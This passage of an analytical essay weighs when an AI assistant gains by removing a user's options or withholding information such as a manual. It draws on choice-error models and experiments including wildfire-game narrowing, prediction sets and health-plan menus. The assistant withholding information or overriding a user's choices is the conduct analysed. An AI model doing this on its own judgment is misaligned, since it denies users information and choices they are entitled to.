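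*Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) models a person who can evaluate only a certain number of options effectively and misses some when there are more. The benefit of a longer menu therefore rises up to that number and then declines. As a very simple example, suppose she looks at two random options from the menu of options worth 2, 1 and 0 and takes the better one. She gets 2 in two of the three cases and 1 in the third, for an average of 1.667. Removing either of the lesser options raises this to 2, and removing both raises it no further.

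An assistant that doesn't know which options are good gains nothing here by removing one at random, because she was already ignoring one at random. Removing one would help if a shorter menu made her judge the remaining options better. Manski and Sheshinski think this is plausible, because working out each option's value takes effort. For example, if dropping the worst option raised her β from 1 to 1.5, she would get 1.818 from the other two instead of 1.731.

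### Near-copies

The flaw that Debreu pointed out with his second bicycle can greatly exaggerate the case for removing options. At β = 1, someone choosing between an option worth 2 and an option worth 0 picks the better one 88% of the time. If the menu has ten copies of the option worth 0, that probability falls to 7.39 / 17.39, or 42%. Her expected utility drops from 1.76 to 0.85, so an assistant would calculate that removing nine of the copies more than doubles her expected utility.

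Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a correction for robots that predict how people will move. There are infinitely many paths around an obstacle, most of them nearly the same as others, so the problem comes up constantly. Their model divides each option's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × U(a)) / Σ s(a, b),

where s(a, b) measures how similar a and b are, and the sum includes a itself. The similarity falls off along a bell curve as the features of the two options move apart.

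The similarity s is 1 for identical options and 0 for unrelated ones. If the ten copies are identical, each one's weight is divided by 10, so together they count as one option and she picks the best 88% of the time again. If the copies differ enough that s is 0.5 between any two, each one's weight is divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so together they count as 1.8 options and she picks the best 80% of the time.

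Bobu and colleagues tested the similarity model on 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other group had the same choice plus two equally short routes on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the similarity model predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the similarity model's.

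With only 37 people in the second group, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. More importantly for an assistant, all of these routes were equally good. The study shows that near-copies of a good option attract fewer people than the formula predicts. The same is probably true of near-copies of a bad option, but the experiment didn't test that.

The correction also depends on which differences people notice. Two software packages that look identical to the assistant may look quite different to the person who has to use them. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that a robot learns preferences best when its model matches how people choose. So applying the correction to someone who treats near-copies as separate options would make the assistant learn that person's preferences less accurately.

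The correction doesn't affect the choice between the two help pages. With only two options, both are equally crowded, so their odds stay the same.

### The cost of a misjudged β

An assistant can model the form of a person's errors correctly and still be wrong about how often she errs. Suppose one option is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and the assistant is 80% sure which is which. It assumes her β is 1, which would make her right 73% of the time, so it decides for her and she gets 0.80 on average. If her β is really 3, she would have averaged 0.95 by choosing for herself.

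The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If the assistant assumes a β of 3 and her β is really 1, it lets her choose and she gets 0.73 instead of 0.80, a loss of 0.07 compared with 0.15 in the first case. An assistant that thinks β is either 1 or 3 should therefore decide for her only if it is at least 69% sure that β is 1.

The first mistake is also harder to discover, because an assistant that chooses for her gets no evidence about how well she would have chosen.

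A wrong β causes no problem for the robot that learned about tea and coffee, because its two-order rule held for every β. It does cause problems when an assistant's confidence comes from a source other than the user's own choices, such as data about other users, and the assistant has to compare that confidence with a guess at the user's accuracy.

### A planner with many people to serve

Manski and Sheshinski study a planner who chooses a menu for people with varied tastes. A policy's average loss depends on how much worse each option is than a person's favourite, multiplied by how often the person picks it. They complain that behavioural economists have done much more to document mistakes than to measure the resulting losses. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, for example, people's choices between disease-control programmes changed greatly with the wording. But all the programmes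 had the same expected number of survivors, so someone who cared only about that number would lose nothing by being swayed.

The planner's simplest decision is between a mandate, which gives everyone the same option, and free choice from the full menu. If people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, the best mandate does at least as well as free choice, because free choice gives a weighted average of what the options are worth to the population, while the mandate gives the highest of those values. Under constant error, free choice does better once α is large enough.

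Other results require less knowledge of the error pattern. If people misjudge the value of each option by at most δ, nobody can lose more than 2δ, because at worst they overrate a bad option by δ and underrate the best one by δ. Suppose that 80% of people get 1 from A and 0 from B, and the rest get the reverse. Perfect choosers would average 1 and the best mandate gives 0.8, so free choice is certain to beat the mandate if δ is below 0.1. This bound is cautious, since errors below 0.5 can't change anyone's choice when the options differ by 1. If the planner knows only that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, it can conclude only that people do at least as well as they would by choosing at random.

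With Boltzmann errors the planner can calculate the best menu exactly, but it doesn't change with β in any tidy way. In Manski and Sheshinski's example, three people live on a line at −0.5, 1 and 2, and there could be stores at 0.5, 1 and 1.6. Each person loses the square of the distance to the store she picks. Working through the formula gives these average utilities:

| β | Store at 1 only | Stores at 0.5 and 1 | Stores at 0.5 and 1.6 | All three |
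|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **−1.083** | −1.098 | −1.273 | −1.208 |
| 0.2 | −1.083 | **−1.072** | −1.146 | −1.124 |
| 1 | −1.083 | −0.889 | **−0.600** | −0.699 |
| 4 | −1.083 | −0.695 | −0.485 | **−0.436** |

The best menu changes at β of about 0.16, 0.28 and 2.43. The store at 1 is the best single store, but the planner should close it when β passes 0.28 and reopen it when β passes 2.43. Between those values, it mostly distracts the two people at the ends, while the person in the middle loses little by going to either of the other stores. These results follow from the locations Manski and Sheshinski print, but differ from the sets and cut-offs they describe in their text. Their main conclusion still holds that the best menu doesn't simply grow as people become more accurate.

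The same arithmetic applies to an assistant with one user if it has three equally likely guesses about what she wants. As its estimate of β rose, it would offer her the compromise option, remove it and then bring it back, which would probably baffle her.

Whether free choice beats a mandate also depends on who makes the mistakes. In *Socially Desirable Limits on Individual Choice*, a lecture that contains an early version of the store example, Sheshinski (2012) concludes that having some fraction of highly accurate people is not enough to justify the full menu. In the population where 80% prefer A, if those people never err and the other 20% choose at random, free choice gives an average of 0.9, compared with the mandate's 0.8. If the 20% never err and the 80% choose at random, free choice gives only 0.6.

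Manski and Sheshinski conclude that a planner can rarely know enough to find the best policy, and that economists should stop writing as if it could. Suppose the planner knows only that each of two treatments works for half of all patients. If each patient responds to exactly one treatment, free choice cures everybody when all patients choose correctly and nobody when they all choose wrongly. The planner therefore can't predict how well free choice would do, even though it knows exactly how well mandating either treatment would do. Manski and Sheshinski recommend using rules for deciding under uncertainty, such as minimax regret, rather than optimising a model that nobody has good reason to believe.

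An assistant can watch one person make many decisions, which a government usually can't, so it is somewhat better placed to tell which error model fits that person. But the choices it typically sees may not be enough to settle this, and changing the error model alone can turn a gain from withholding into no gain or a loss.

### Systematic bias

All the errors so far have been random. A person may also err in the same direction every time, for example because she overrates a flag that she is used to. Suppose that she overrates flag 2 by 2 and makes no other mistakes. She goes wrong only when she learns that flag 1 is better by 1. The manual is therefore worth

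(7 + 0 + 7 + 1) / 4 = 3.75

to her, while the summary is worth the full 4, because a gap of 4 is enough to overcome her habit. If she overrates flag 2 by 5, the manual is still worth 3.75, but the summary is worth only 2, since she now picks flag 2 whatever the summary recommends. So withholding the manual gains 0.25 in the first case and loses 1.75 in the second. These are much larger amounts than the 0.066 at stake under the Boltzmann formula, and the assistant needs to know the size of her bias to get the sign right.

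People may also have biased beliefs about the facts. In Manski and Sheshinski's example, a patient should have routine checks if her risk of an illness is below some threshold and more aggressive treatment if it is above. One American guideline for breast cancer puts the threshold at a five-year risk of 1.7%. A woman whose risk is 5% but who thinks it is 30% still makes the right decision. If she thinks it is 1%, she makes the wrong one, even though 1% is much closer to the truth than 30%. Correcting a false belief helps her only if it moves her across the threshold, and withholding information would leave the belief in place.

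Bias strengthens the case for removing an option, but only if it is the option the person overrates. On the menu with utilities 2, 1 and 0, a person who overrates the worst option by 3 picks it every time and gets 0. Removing that option raises her utility to 2, while removing the middle one changes nothing.

An assistant is also least likely to recognise this kind of error, because someone who always picks the same bad option never contradicts herself, as someone who errs at random eventually would. Her choices look exactly like those of someone who wants that option. An assistant that learns her preferences from her choices would conclude that the option is her favourite and might remove the other two.

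## Whether real people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula

The Boltzmann formula has three implications that matter for filtering and that experiments can test. First, mistakes become rarer as the utility gap between options grows. Second, the absolute size of the gap matters, so people choose more accurately when more is at stake. Third, once the utilities of two options are fixed, neither the rest of the menu nor the wording of the options changes the odds of choosing one over the other.

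### Gaps between gambles

Psychologists have tested models of choice most heavily on gambles. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Participants received real money based on one of their choices.

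One of the fitted models is the Boltzmann formula with a learned utility function. A neural network learns how much each sum of money is worth to people, the model averages those values weighted by the stated probabilities, and the formula turns the averages into choice probabilities. For 81.4% of the gamble pairs outside its training data, this model correctly predicted which gamble most people would prefer. Letting the model distort the probabilities as well raised the figure to 82.3%. A network with no restrictions on how it combined the information about both gambles reached 84.8%.

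The formula predicts fairly well which gamble people favour, and even the most flexible rival improves on it by only a few points. This gives some support to the case for removing options, since people lean towards the better option but often choose another. It provides little evidence about withholding observations, because the case for that depends on how fast errors fall as the gap between options grows. The 81.4% figure doesn't measure this, since it depends only on which gamble the model favours, and a constant-error model with the same utilities would always favour the same one.

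Expected utility did particularly badly on dominated pairs, where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. Peterson and colleagues therefore built a model that skips the utility calculation for these pairs and gives them all the same probability of a mistake. For other pairs, it blends two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities. The model reached 84.2%, almost as good as the unrestricted network, and needed less data.

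The two command flags are a dominated pair, because H knows that the better flag is worth at least 1 and the worse one 0, whichever help page she reads. If people err at a single fixed rate on all such pairs, the assistant gains nothing by withholding the manual, though it would still gain by removing the worse flag. One rate for every dominated pair is surely a simplification, and the difference in value between the options may also affect how often people err. But a constant error rate looks like a serious alternative to the Boltzmann formula for the kind of choice that Emmons and colleagues used to derive the incentive to withhold.

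### Raising the stakes

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people make fewer mistakes when a lot of money depends on the answer. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi puzzles with objectively correct answers. The bonus for a correct answer was either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000, which is more than the typical participant's monthly income.

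Each question in the cognitive reflection test has a tempting wrong answer. In one of the base-rate problems, participants judge how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. In the Wason selection task, they decide which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule. The base-rate and Wason problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive version.

| Puzzle | Correct at standard pay | Change at 100 times the pay, in percentage points | Largest improvement consistent with the data (95% interval) |
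|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Wason task, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Wason task, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the first change is statistically significant. A sixth puzzle measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on people's estimates, and higher pay didn't reduce it either. The students did try harder, taking 39% longer on average when the bonus was large. A panel of 68 researchers and students had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter.

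The Boltzmann formula implies that the larger bonus should have improved accuracy much more than it did. In the intuitive version, 59% of answers were right at standard pay, and 62% were right when the bonus was 100 times as large. There are 16 ways to choose which of four cards to turn over, and only one earns the bonus. For the formula to give 59%, the right answer must have a weight of 21.6 against 1 for each of the other 15, since 21.6 / 36.6 = 0.59. If the larger bonus had been worth only twice as much to the students as the standard one, the weight would have risen to 21.6², or about 466, and 97% of answers would have been right.

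This comparison is a little unfair to the formula. A Boltzmann-rational person knows which option is better, but many of these students didn't. They rated their confidence in the Wason tasks at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of them got the abstract version wrong. Under the formula, someone who is sure of a wrong answer would choose it more reliably as the stakes rose. So the experiment shows that many mistakes come from misunderstanding, which more money doesn't correct, but it doesn't rule out graded error among people who understand their options.

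*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) provides similar evidence. In its experiments, people gathered information almost optimally and lost accuracy mainly when drawing conclusions from it. In Emmons and colleagues' model, by contrast, H draws every conclusion perfectly and errs only when she acts.

For hard problems, these findings strengthen the case for removing options when the stakes are high. If a person's accuracy barely improves with the stakes, an assistant has little reason to defer to her more on important decisions than on trivial ones. An assistant that estimated β from such a person's small decisions would greatly overestimate how well she makes large ones.

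The case for withholding observations becomes weaker, because the summary helps H only if her accuracy rises steeply with the stakes. On the cognitive reflection test, each tenfold increase in pay reduced the error rate by only about five percentage points. Suppose H picks the wrong flag 27% of the time at a gap of 1 and improves at that rate as the gap grows. She then loses 0.93 on average with the manual and 0.96 with the summary, so the assistant should open the manual.

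Enke and colleagues also say their results cast some doubt on the idea that people are biased because they sensibly save effort. If the students had been making mistakes because accuracy wasn't worth the trouble, a month's income should have changed that. This counts against the effort interpretation of the noise, at least for puzzles like these, where extra thinking seems to help very little. Each additional minute went with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer.

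### The rest of the menu

The gamble data contradict the Boltzmann formula's assumption that an option's utility doesn't depend on what else is available. When Peterson and colleagues let the value of an outcome depend on the outcomes of both gambles, their predictions became much more accurate. Letting it depend only on the other outcomes of the same gamble helped much less. In their final model, the best predictors of which utility function people seemed to apply were the highest outcome, the lowest outcome and how much the outcomes varied.

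This is roughly what we'd expect if people judge a gap against the range of values in front of them, but it doesn't show that they simply divide each gap by the range. Several existing theories that include some form of context predicted these choices no better than prospect theory, the standard psychological account in which people dislike losses more than they like equal gains and give too much weight to small probabilities.

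If people do judge gaps in value between options relative to the range of values, the case for removing an extremely bad option becomes stronger. The case for withholding information could become stronger or weaker, depending on which values the person is comparing.

These experiments offered only two gambles at a time, so they can't show how people choose from long menus. The route experiment by Bobu and colleagues is still informative on that question. It weakens the case for removing options that closely resemble others, but not the case for withholding observations.

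### The wording of the options

The Nairobi experiment also tested whether the way a problem is described affects accuracy. It used two versions of the Wason task with the same logic. The abstract version was about numbers and colours on cards, while the intuitive version asked which customers in a bar need to be checked for underage drinking. Across all levels of pay, 14% of answers to the abstract version were correct, compared with 57% for the intuitive one. This difference of 43 points is several times the effect that a month's income could plausibly have had.

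The share of correct answers to the base-rate problem also rose, from 11% to 26%, when the problem used counts of people instead of probabilities and included a diagram. Without a bonus, students spent longer on this clearer version, 425 seconds compared with 335 on the abstract one.

These results therefore give an assistant good reason to care which document a person reads, and to show her the clearer one, whatever its length. They don't justify hiding how much is at stake. They also weaken the case for removing options, because someone who chooses badly from one description may choose well from another.

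How choices are presented also seems to affect β. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choice that gives people one β for gains and another for losses. When the experiment stated the gambles explicitly, people were much more decisive about one than the other. When it left the gambles implicit, the two values were roughly equal. An estimate of β from one format may therefore be badly wrong in another. This weakens the case for withholding the manual more than the case for removing an option the assistant knows to be worse, because withholding the manual does harm when β is low.

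The setting can even change what people care about. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) describes a theory in which shoppers first classify a purchase as a treat or a practical matter. Jam in a farm shop looks like a treat, so they pay more attention to its quality, while the same jam in a convenience store looks like a staple, so they pay more attention to its price. If the theory is right, there may be no single utility gap for the assistant to calculate, because a page that frames the choice differently could change which jam a shopper wants. It isn't obvious which of her two choices would be the mistake.

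The complexity of a decision raises similar problems. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on people's choices in more than 2,400 two-player games. The networks predicted these choices better than existing theories did, and showed that people reason differently in different games. An assistant therefore can't safely apply a β estimated from easy decisions to hard ones.

Most of this research also uses options with exact numbers, which real help pages seldom provide. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) begins to address the more realistic case, with 1,000 choices between options described in words. Without exact numbers, people have to estimate how much better one option is than the other, and they may be wrong.

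### Models of human feedback

AI researchers know that the formula is imperfect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a widely used model that several critics have challenged, leading to a range of adaptations. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of people should be personal, contextual and dynamic. For example, a doctor may examine an AI system's output more carefully than a smartphone user, a novice may be able to judge how well a task is done even if she can't demonstrate it, and anyone's energy and motivation may change during a session.

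The position paper presents no new data, so it doesn't show how large these differences are. It does suggest that a person's β changes over time, so an assistant that correctly worked out in the morning that she was better off with the summary might be wrong by the evening.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what happens when a robot learns someone's goals with the wrong model of her errors. They simulated people with particular biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or an illusion of control, because nobody can observe a real person's true goals to check the robot's answer. When the robot treated a biased person as merely noisy, its estimate of her goals was sometimes worse than the one it started with. A robot that assumed the right type of bias did better, even if it was wrong about the strength.

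That result weakens the case for removing options, because the assistant needs to know which ones are bad for her. If it learned her goals using the wrong error model, relying on what it learned may be worse than having no evidence at all. Withholding information is less affected, because it requires a reliable estimate of β but not knowledge of her goals.

Chan and colleagues also found that errors can be useful to a robot that models them correctly. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal how strongly she prefers an option, whereas the choices of someone who always picks her favourite reveal only which option she likes best. This is because a Boltzmann-rational person picks the less-preferred option more often when the two are close in value to her. An assistant that removes her options to prevent mistakes loses this information.

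*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) keeps the formula but applies it to whole ways of behaving instead of single actions. In the usual model, someone who makes a mistake is no more likely to repeat it than anyone else with the same β. The paper's model allows that she may have a habit of making it, which an assistant can learn after watching her for a short time. This model predicted people's behaviour better than the usual one did.

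When a person keeps choosing an option out of habit, the assistant has a reason to remove that option if it can tell that the choice is a mistake. Such habits give it no general reason to withhold the size of a gap, as the example of the overrated flag showed.

### What language models assume about people

An assistant built on a language model has expectations about people that it picked up in training, and it may never use the Boltzmann formula. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured these expectations by asking five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a participant would choose in the same 9,831 pairs of gambles.

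When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions matched people's choices best, with a correlation of 0.64. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to the human participants' choices.

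In a trial on 1,000 decisions, the step-by-step predictions were also identical every time, even at a setting that allows the model's answers to vary. They were, in effect, the predictions of a Boltzmann model with a very high β. When the models answered immediately, their predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. An assistant's model of humans may therefore depend on whether it reasons step by step before answering.

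An assistant that expects people to choose perfectly doesn't foresee their mistakes, so it has no reason to filter because of them. In practice, this weakens both incentives, at least for an assistant that relies on such expectations. Such an assistant is more likely to mistake an error for a preference. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what someone wanted from what she chose, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges, who also tend to assume that other people are rational. Users may not notice when an assistant misreads an error this way, since they would often have drawn the same conclusion.

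These models are now several generations old, but some later studies had similar results. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Perfect reasoners would all pick 0, but real players pick higher numbers. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, picked higher numbers against first-year students than against game theorists. But they still overestimated how logically their opponents would play and often lost as a result, according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*.

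Models that simulate people have a similar problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) finds that simulated pupils easily answer vocabulary and inference questions that real pupils struggle with. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models simulating participants in business experiments were more rational than the humans on average, though not in every case. When demand was stable, the best forecaster would have ignored the latest figure. People moved their forecasts 59% of the way towards it, and every model moved less. When demand was unstable, the best response was to move 94% of the way. People moved 89%, and the models again moved less, so they ended up further from the best response than people did.

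Evidence on the newest models mostly concerns their own choices, which may differ from what they expect of people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models with reasoning turned on maximise expected gains by default. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that GPT-5's judgments about games were closer to game theory, and further from human opinion, than those of OpenAI's earlier model o3. But framing can still sway newer models. Sun and colleagues tested 12 of them, including GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard product and a premium one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt described the purchase as something like a treat. Larger models and models that reasoned at length were not reliably less susceptible. An assistant that predicted a user's choice from what it would choose itself could therefore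 overestimate or underestimate how rational the user is.

Training language models on human choices doesn't always correct their tendency to overestimate how well people choose. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, performed near chance in the tasks of *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* and behaved quite unlike the human participants. If such training does succeed, assistants will foresee more of people's mistakes and will have a reason to remove options, which today's models may lack because they expect fewer mistakes.

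## Whether people choose better with fewer options or less information

Some experiments test filtering directly by limiting people's options or information and measuring how well they choose. Any improvement could have several causes. People who err at random have fewer chances to pick a bad option from a shorter menu. If the assistant knows more than they do, they benefit from some of that knowledge when it decides what to remove. A shorter menu may also be easier to think about.

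These explanations make different predictions. If short menus help because they are simpler, removing options at random should help too. If they help because of the assistant's knowledge, people should do about as well when it chooses for them. If people already know which options are good but sometimes choose wrongly by mistake, hearing the assistant's opinion should help them little, but removing the bad options should help.

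### A wildfire game

For *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online to play a game in which fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the other burning tiles may ignite their healthy neighbours. A tile the player doesn't put out stops burning after three turns. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

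An AI agent that had trained on 150,000 simulated games decided which burning tiles the player could select. On each turn, it gives every burning tile a value, which the system rescales so that the best tile has a value of 1 and the worst 0. The player may choose only among tiles within a distance ε of the best. For example, if four tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, she can choose between the first two at ε = 0.1, and among the first three at ε = 0.4. At ε = 1 she can choose any of them, and at ε = 0 she has to follow the agent. (The system also adds a small random amount to the value of every tile except the best, so the cut-off varies a little from turn to turn.)

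To find the best ε, Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 values, with 400 games at each. They also designed a search method that needs fewer games. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, tries the midpoint of each half several times, drops any interval that does clearly worse than the best one, and splits the rest again. This works because the random amount makes neighbouring values of ε give similar average results.

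Players did best when ε was about 0.1. Their reward was then 29.65% higher than that of players who could select any burning tile, and 2.31% higher than that of the agent playing alone. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later ones slightly discounted, so a 30% higher reward means losing about 30% less forest. If an unaided player loses 100 units, the agent alone loses 72.0 and a player with the system loses 70.4. Letting the agent make every move would therefore have achieved about 94% of the improvement.

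Most of the gain comes from the agent's better judgment. It sees the same board as the player but is much better at predicting where the fire will spread. Unaided players may have made random mistakes, misjudged the fire or had too many burning tiles to keep track of. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody was shown the agent's values and left free to ignore them, and nobody played with tiles removed at random.

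The extra 2.31% is harder to explain by the agent's knowledge. If the agent's values were exactly right, the best ε would be 0, so players seem to have corrected it on some close calls. Narrowing lets the agent decide only where it sees a clear difference, although its higher average accuracy would have favoured giving it every decision. Under the Boltzmann formula, leaving close calls to players should be safe, because a mistake between two nearly equal options loses little value. Still, picking the best of 40 settings and measuring its advantage on the same games tends to exaggerate a small advantage.

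Straitouri and colleagues also used softmax choice when they planned the study. Thirty volunteers first played without help, and the researchers built simulated players to match their results. Some simulated players always took the tile that a simple rule scored highest, while others made a softmax choice based on the same scores. When the system removed tiles, the simulated players chose among the rest in the same way. Both the simulated and the real players did best with ε between 0 and 0.3. A crude model of human error could therefore suggest roughly how much to narrow the options, though its range covers almost a third of the possible values.

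### Choosing from an AI's shortlist

Members of the same group had already tested shortlists on a simpler task. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 people to sort blurry images into 16 categories, such as cat, truck or bottle. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and an image classifier 84.8%.

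The classifier scores each label, and the system shows people only the labels that score above a cut-off. This shortlist is called a prediction set. The designers use 120 images with known labels to set the cut-off so that the list contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. At 95%, people who can't choose outside the list get the other 5% of images wrong. To match their unaided accuracy of 76%, they have to pick the right label from 80% of the lists that contain it, since 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. To match the classifier, they have to pick it from 89% of those lists.

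Under the Boltzmann formula, a shorter list could help a lot. Suppose someone picks the right label from all 16 with probability 0.76 and is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones. The right label then has a weight of 47.5, compared with 1 for each of the others. If the system cuts the list to four labels, including the right one, the person picks it with probability 47.5 / 50.5, or 94%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the classifier tends to drop labels the person would hardly ever have picked and keep the plausible ones. In the experiment, people were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right label, except on easy images that they almost always labeled correctly anyway.

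Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested a lenient version of the system. It showed people the same shortlists but added an "Other" option, which let them pick any label outside the list. People did worse with this version at every competitive cut-off.

This comparison is the cleanest test of option removal among these experiments, because both groups saw the same shortlists and differed only in what they were allowed to choose. Someone who chose perfectly could not have done worse with the extra option. The result shows that people can benefit from losing options even when they have the information the assistant used to remove them, or at least its shortlist.

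This doesn't show that people's errors were random. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) explains that people who can choose a label outside the list need to know when to do so. Someone who trusts her own judgment too much will go outside the list too often, and someone who errs at random will sometimes do so by accident. Both papers note that, in the lenient version, people got fewer cases right when the list lacked the right label than they got wrong when the list contained it. But the second number includes cases where people chose a wrong label from the list, which the strict version doesn't prevent.

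The study also compared two ways of setting the cut-off that determines how many options are removed. An earlier version of the system calculated it by assuming that people choose according to a logit model, which has the Boltzmann form. The new version learns it from real answers. It assumes that someone who picks the right label from a list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it, so each answer provides evidence about many cut-offs. Removing options helped in this task, but the cut-offs learned from real answers gave significantly higher accuracy than the one based on the logit model.

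### Longer menus without AI

Psychologists have long studied choice overload, the idea that having many options is harmful in itself. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, a shop offered customers a tasting of either six or 24 jams. Of those who saw the small display, 30% bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw the large one.

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The average effect was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95% interval −0.09 to 0.12). Results varied a lot between experiments, and published papers were more likely to report overload than unpublished ones. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in a German supermarket, he found no harm from the larger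 display.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), by contrast, found a significant overall effect in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* once they accounted for the conditions that make overload more or less likely. The two results are compatible if long menus cause trouble in some situations and help in others. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people who had expertise or clear preferences did better with more options.

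Neither meta-analysis reveals much about whether people chose well. The experiments mostly measured how satisfied people were, whether they chose anything at all, or how much they consumed. Someone may enjoy choosing from 30 chocolates less and still pick a better one. (Iyengar and Lepper did find that students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from, but that is a rare measure of performance.)

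The experiments were also usually designed so that no option was clearly better than the rest. When all the options are equally good, the Boltzmann formula predicts no loss from a longer menu, because every choice is as good as any other. An average effect near zero is therefore evidence against the idea that long menus generally confuse people, but not against removing bad options.

More recent field studies have also measured business results. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* finds that as a food delivery platform's range grew, it attracted more new customers, but they ordered less often. The UCLA Anderson Review, reporting on research by Long and colleagues (2024), advises online retailers to run tests to find the most profitable number of products to recommend. An assistant that shares a customer's goals would need to know whether she bought the right thing, which these measures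 don't show.

### Choosing a health plan

Health insurance provides better evidence on the quality of choices, because researchers can calculate what each plan would have cost a person. Abaluck and Gruber (2022), in *When Less is More*, studied school employees in Oregon between 2008 and 2012. The state negotiated a set of plans, and each of its roughly 240 school districts decided which to offer. Fewer than half the employees chose the cheapest plan available to them. On average they could have saved more than $500 a year, about a fifth of what they spent on premiums and care.

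The number of plans offered varied between districts and over time. The state set the prices, so offering fewer plans didn't change what each one cost. Abaluck and Gruber compared costs within each district as its menu changed, controlling for employees' medical spending. The first column of results below shows how much more employees paid than with a menu of two plans.

| Plans on the menu | Extra yearly cost compared with two plans | Average cost if everyone chose the way people do from a menu this long |
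|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0 | $2,785 |
| 3 | $105 | $2,770 |
| 4 | $128 | $2,736 |
| 5 | $302 | $2,713 |
| 6 | $224 | $2,740 |
| 7 | $450 | $2,790 |

These figures cover only the largest insurer, and nearly all of its plans gave access to the same doctors and hospitals. Before 2012, districts could offer at most four plans. After the state lifted this limit, the average menu grew from 3.5 plans to 5.4. The same comparison suggests that this growth raised costs by $157 per employee.

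The last column tests whether long menus make people choose worse. Abaluck and Gruber fitted a separate logit model for each menu length, then used each model to predict what people would choose from all the menus in the data. If long menus confused people, the models fitted to them should have produced higher costs. There is no clear trend, and the costs from the two-plan and seven-plan models differ by only $5.

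Employees paid more on longer menus because the additional plans were worse. When a plan's average cost was $1,000 higher, districts were ten percentage points less likely to offer it, so local administrators evidently had some idea of which plans were poor value. Abaluck and Gruber found in earlier work on drug plans that removing plans at random would not have helped. The benefit of a short menu here therefore depends on the knowledge of whoever shortens it.

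It also depends on people choosing badly, since perfect choosers would have ignored the extra plans. This case fits well with the rule that an option does harm if it is worse than what people already get on average. For example, if employees pay $2,600 on average and 15% of them move to a new plan that costs $1,000 more than that, the average rises by $150. The increase doesn't require the exact pattern of errors the Boltzmann formula predicts.

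Many of the errors look systematic. Employees gave premiums more weight than the costs they would pay when they needed care. They also liked low deductibles (the amount a patient pays before insurance starts to cover costs) even when these weren't worth the price. Most stayed in their old plan, and those who switched tended to choose a plan listed near it on the comparison sheet, with little regard for how much they would save. A Boltzmann-rational person would have been more likely to choose plans that saved more money.

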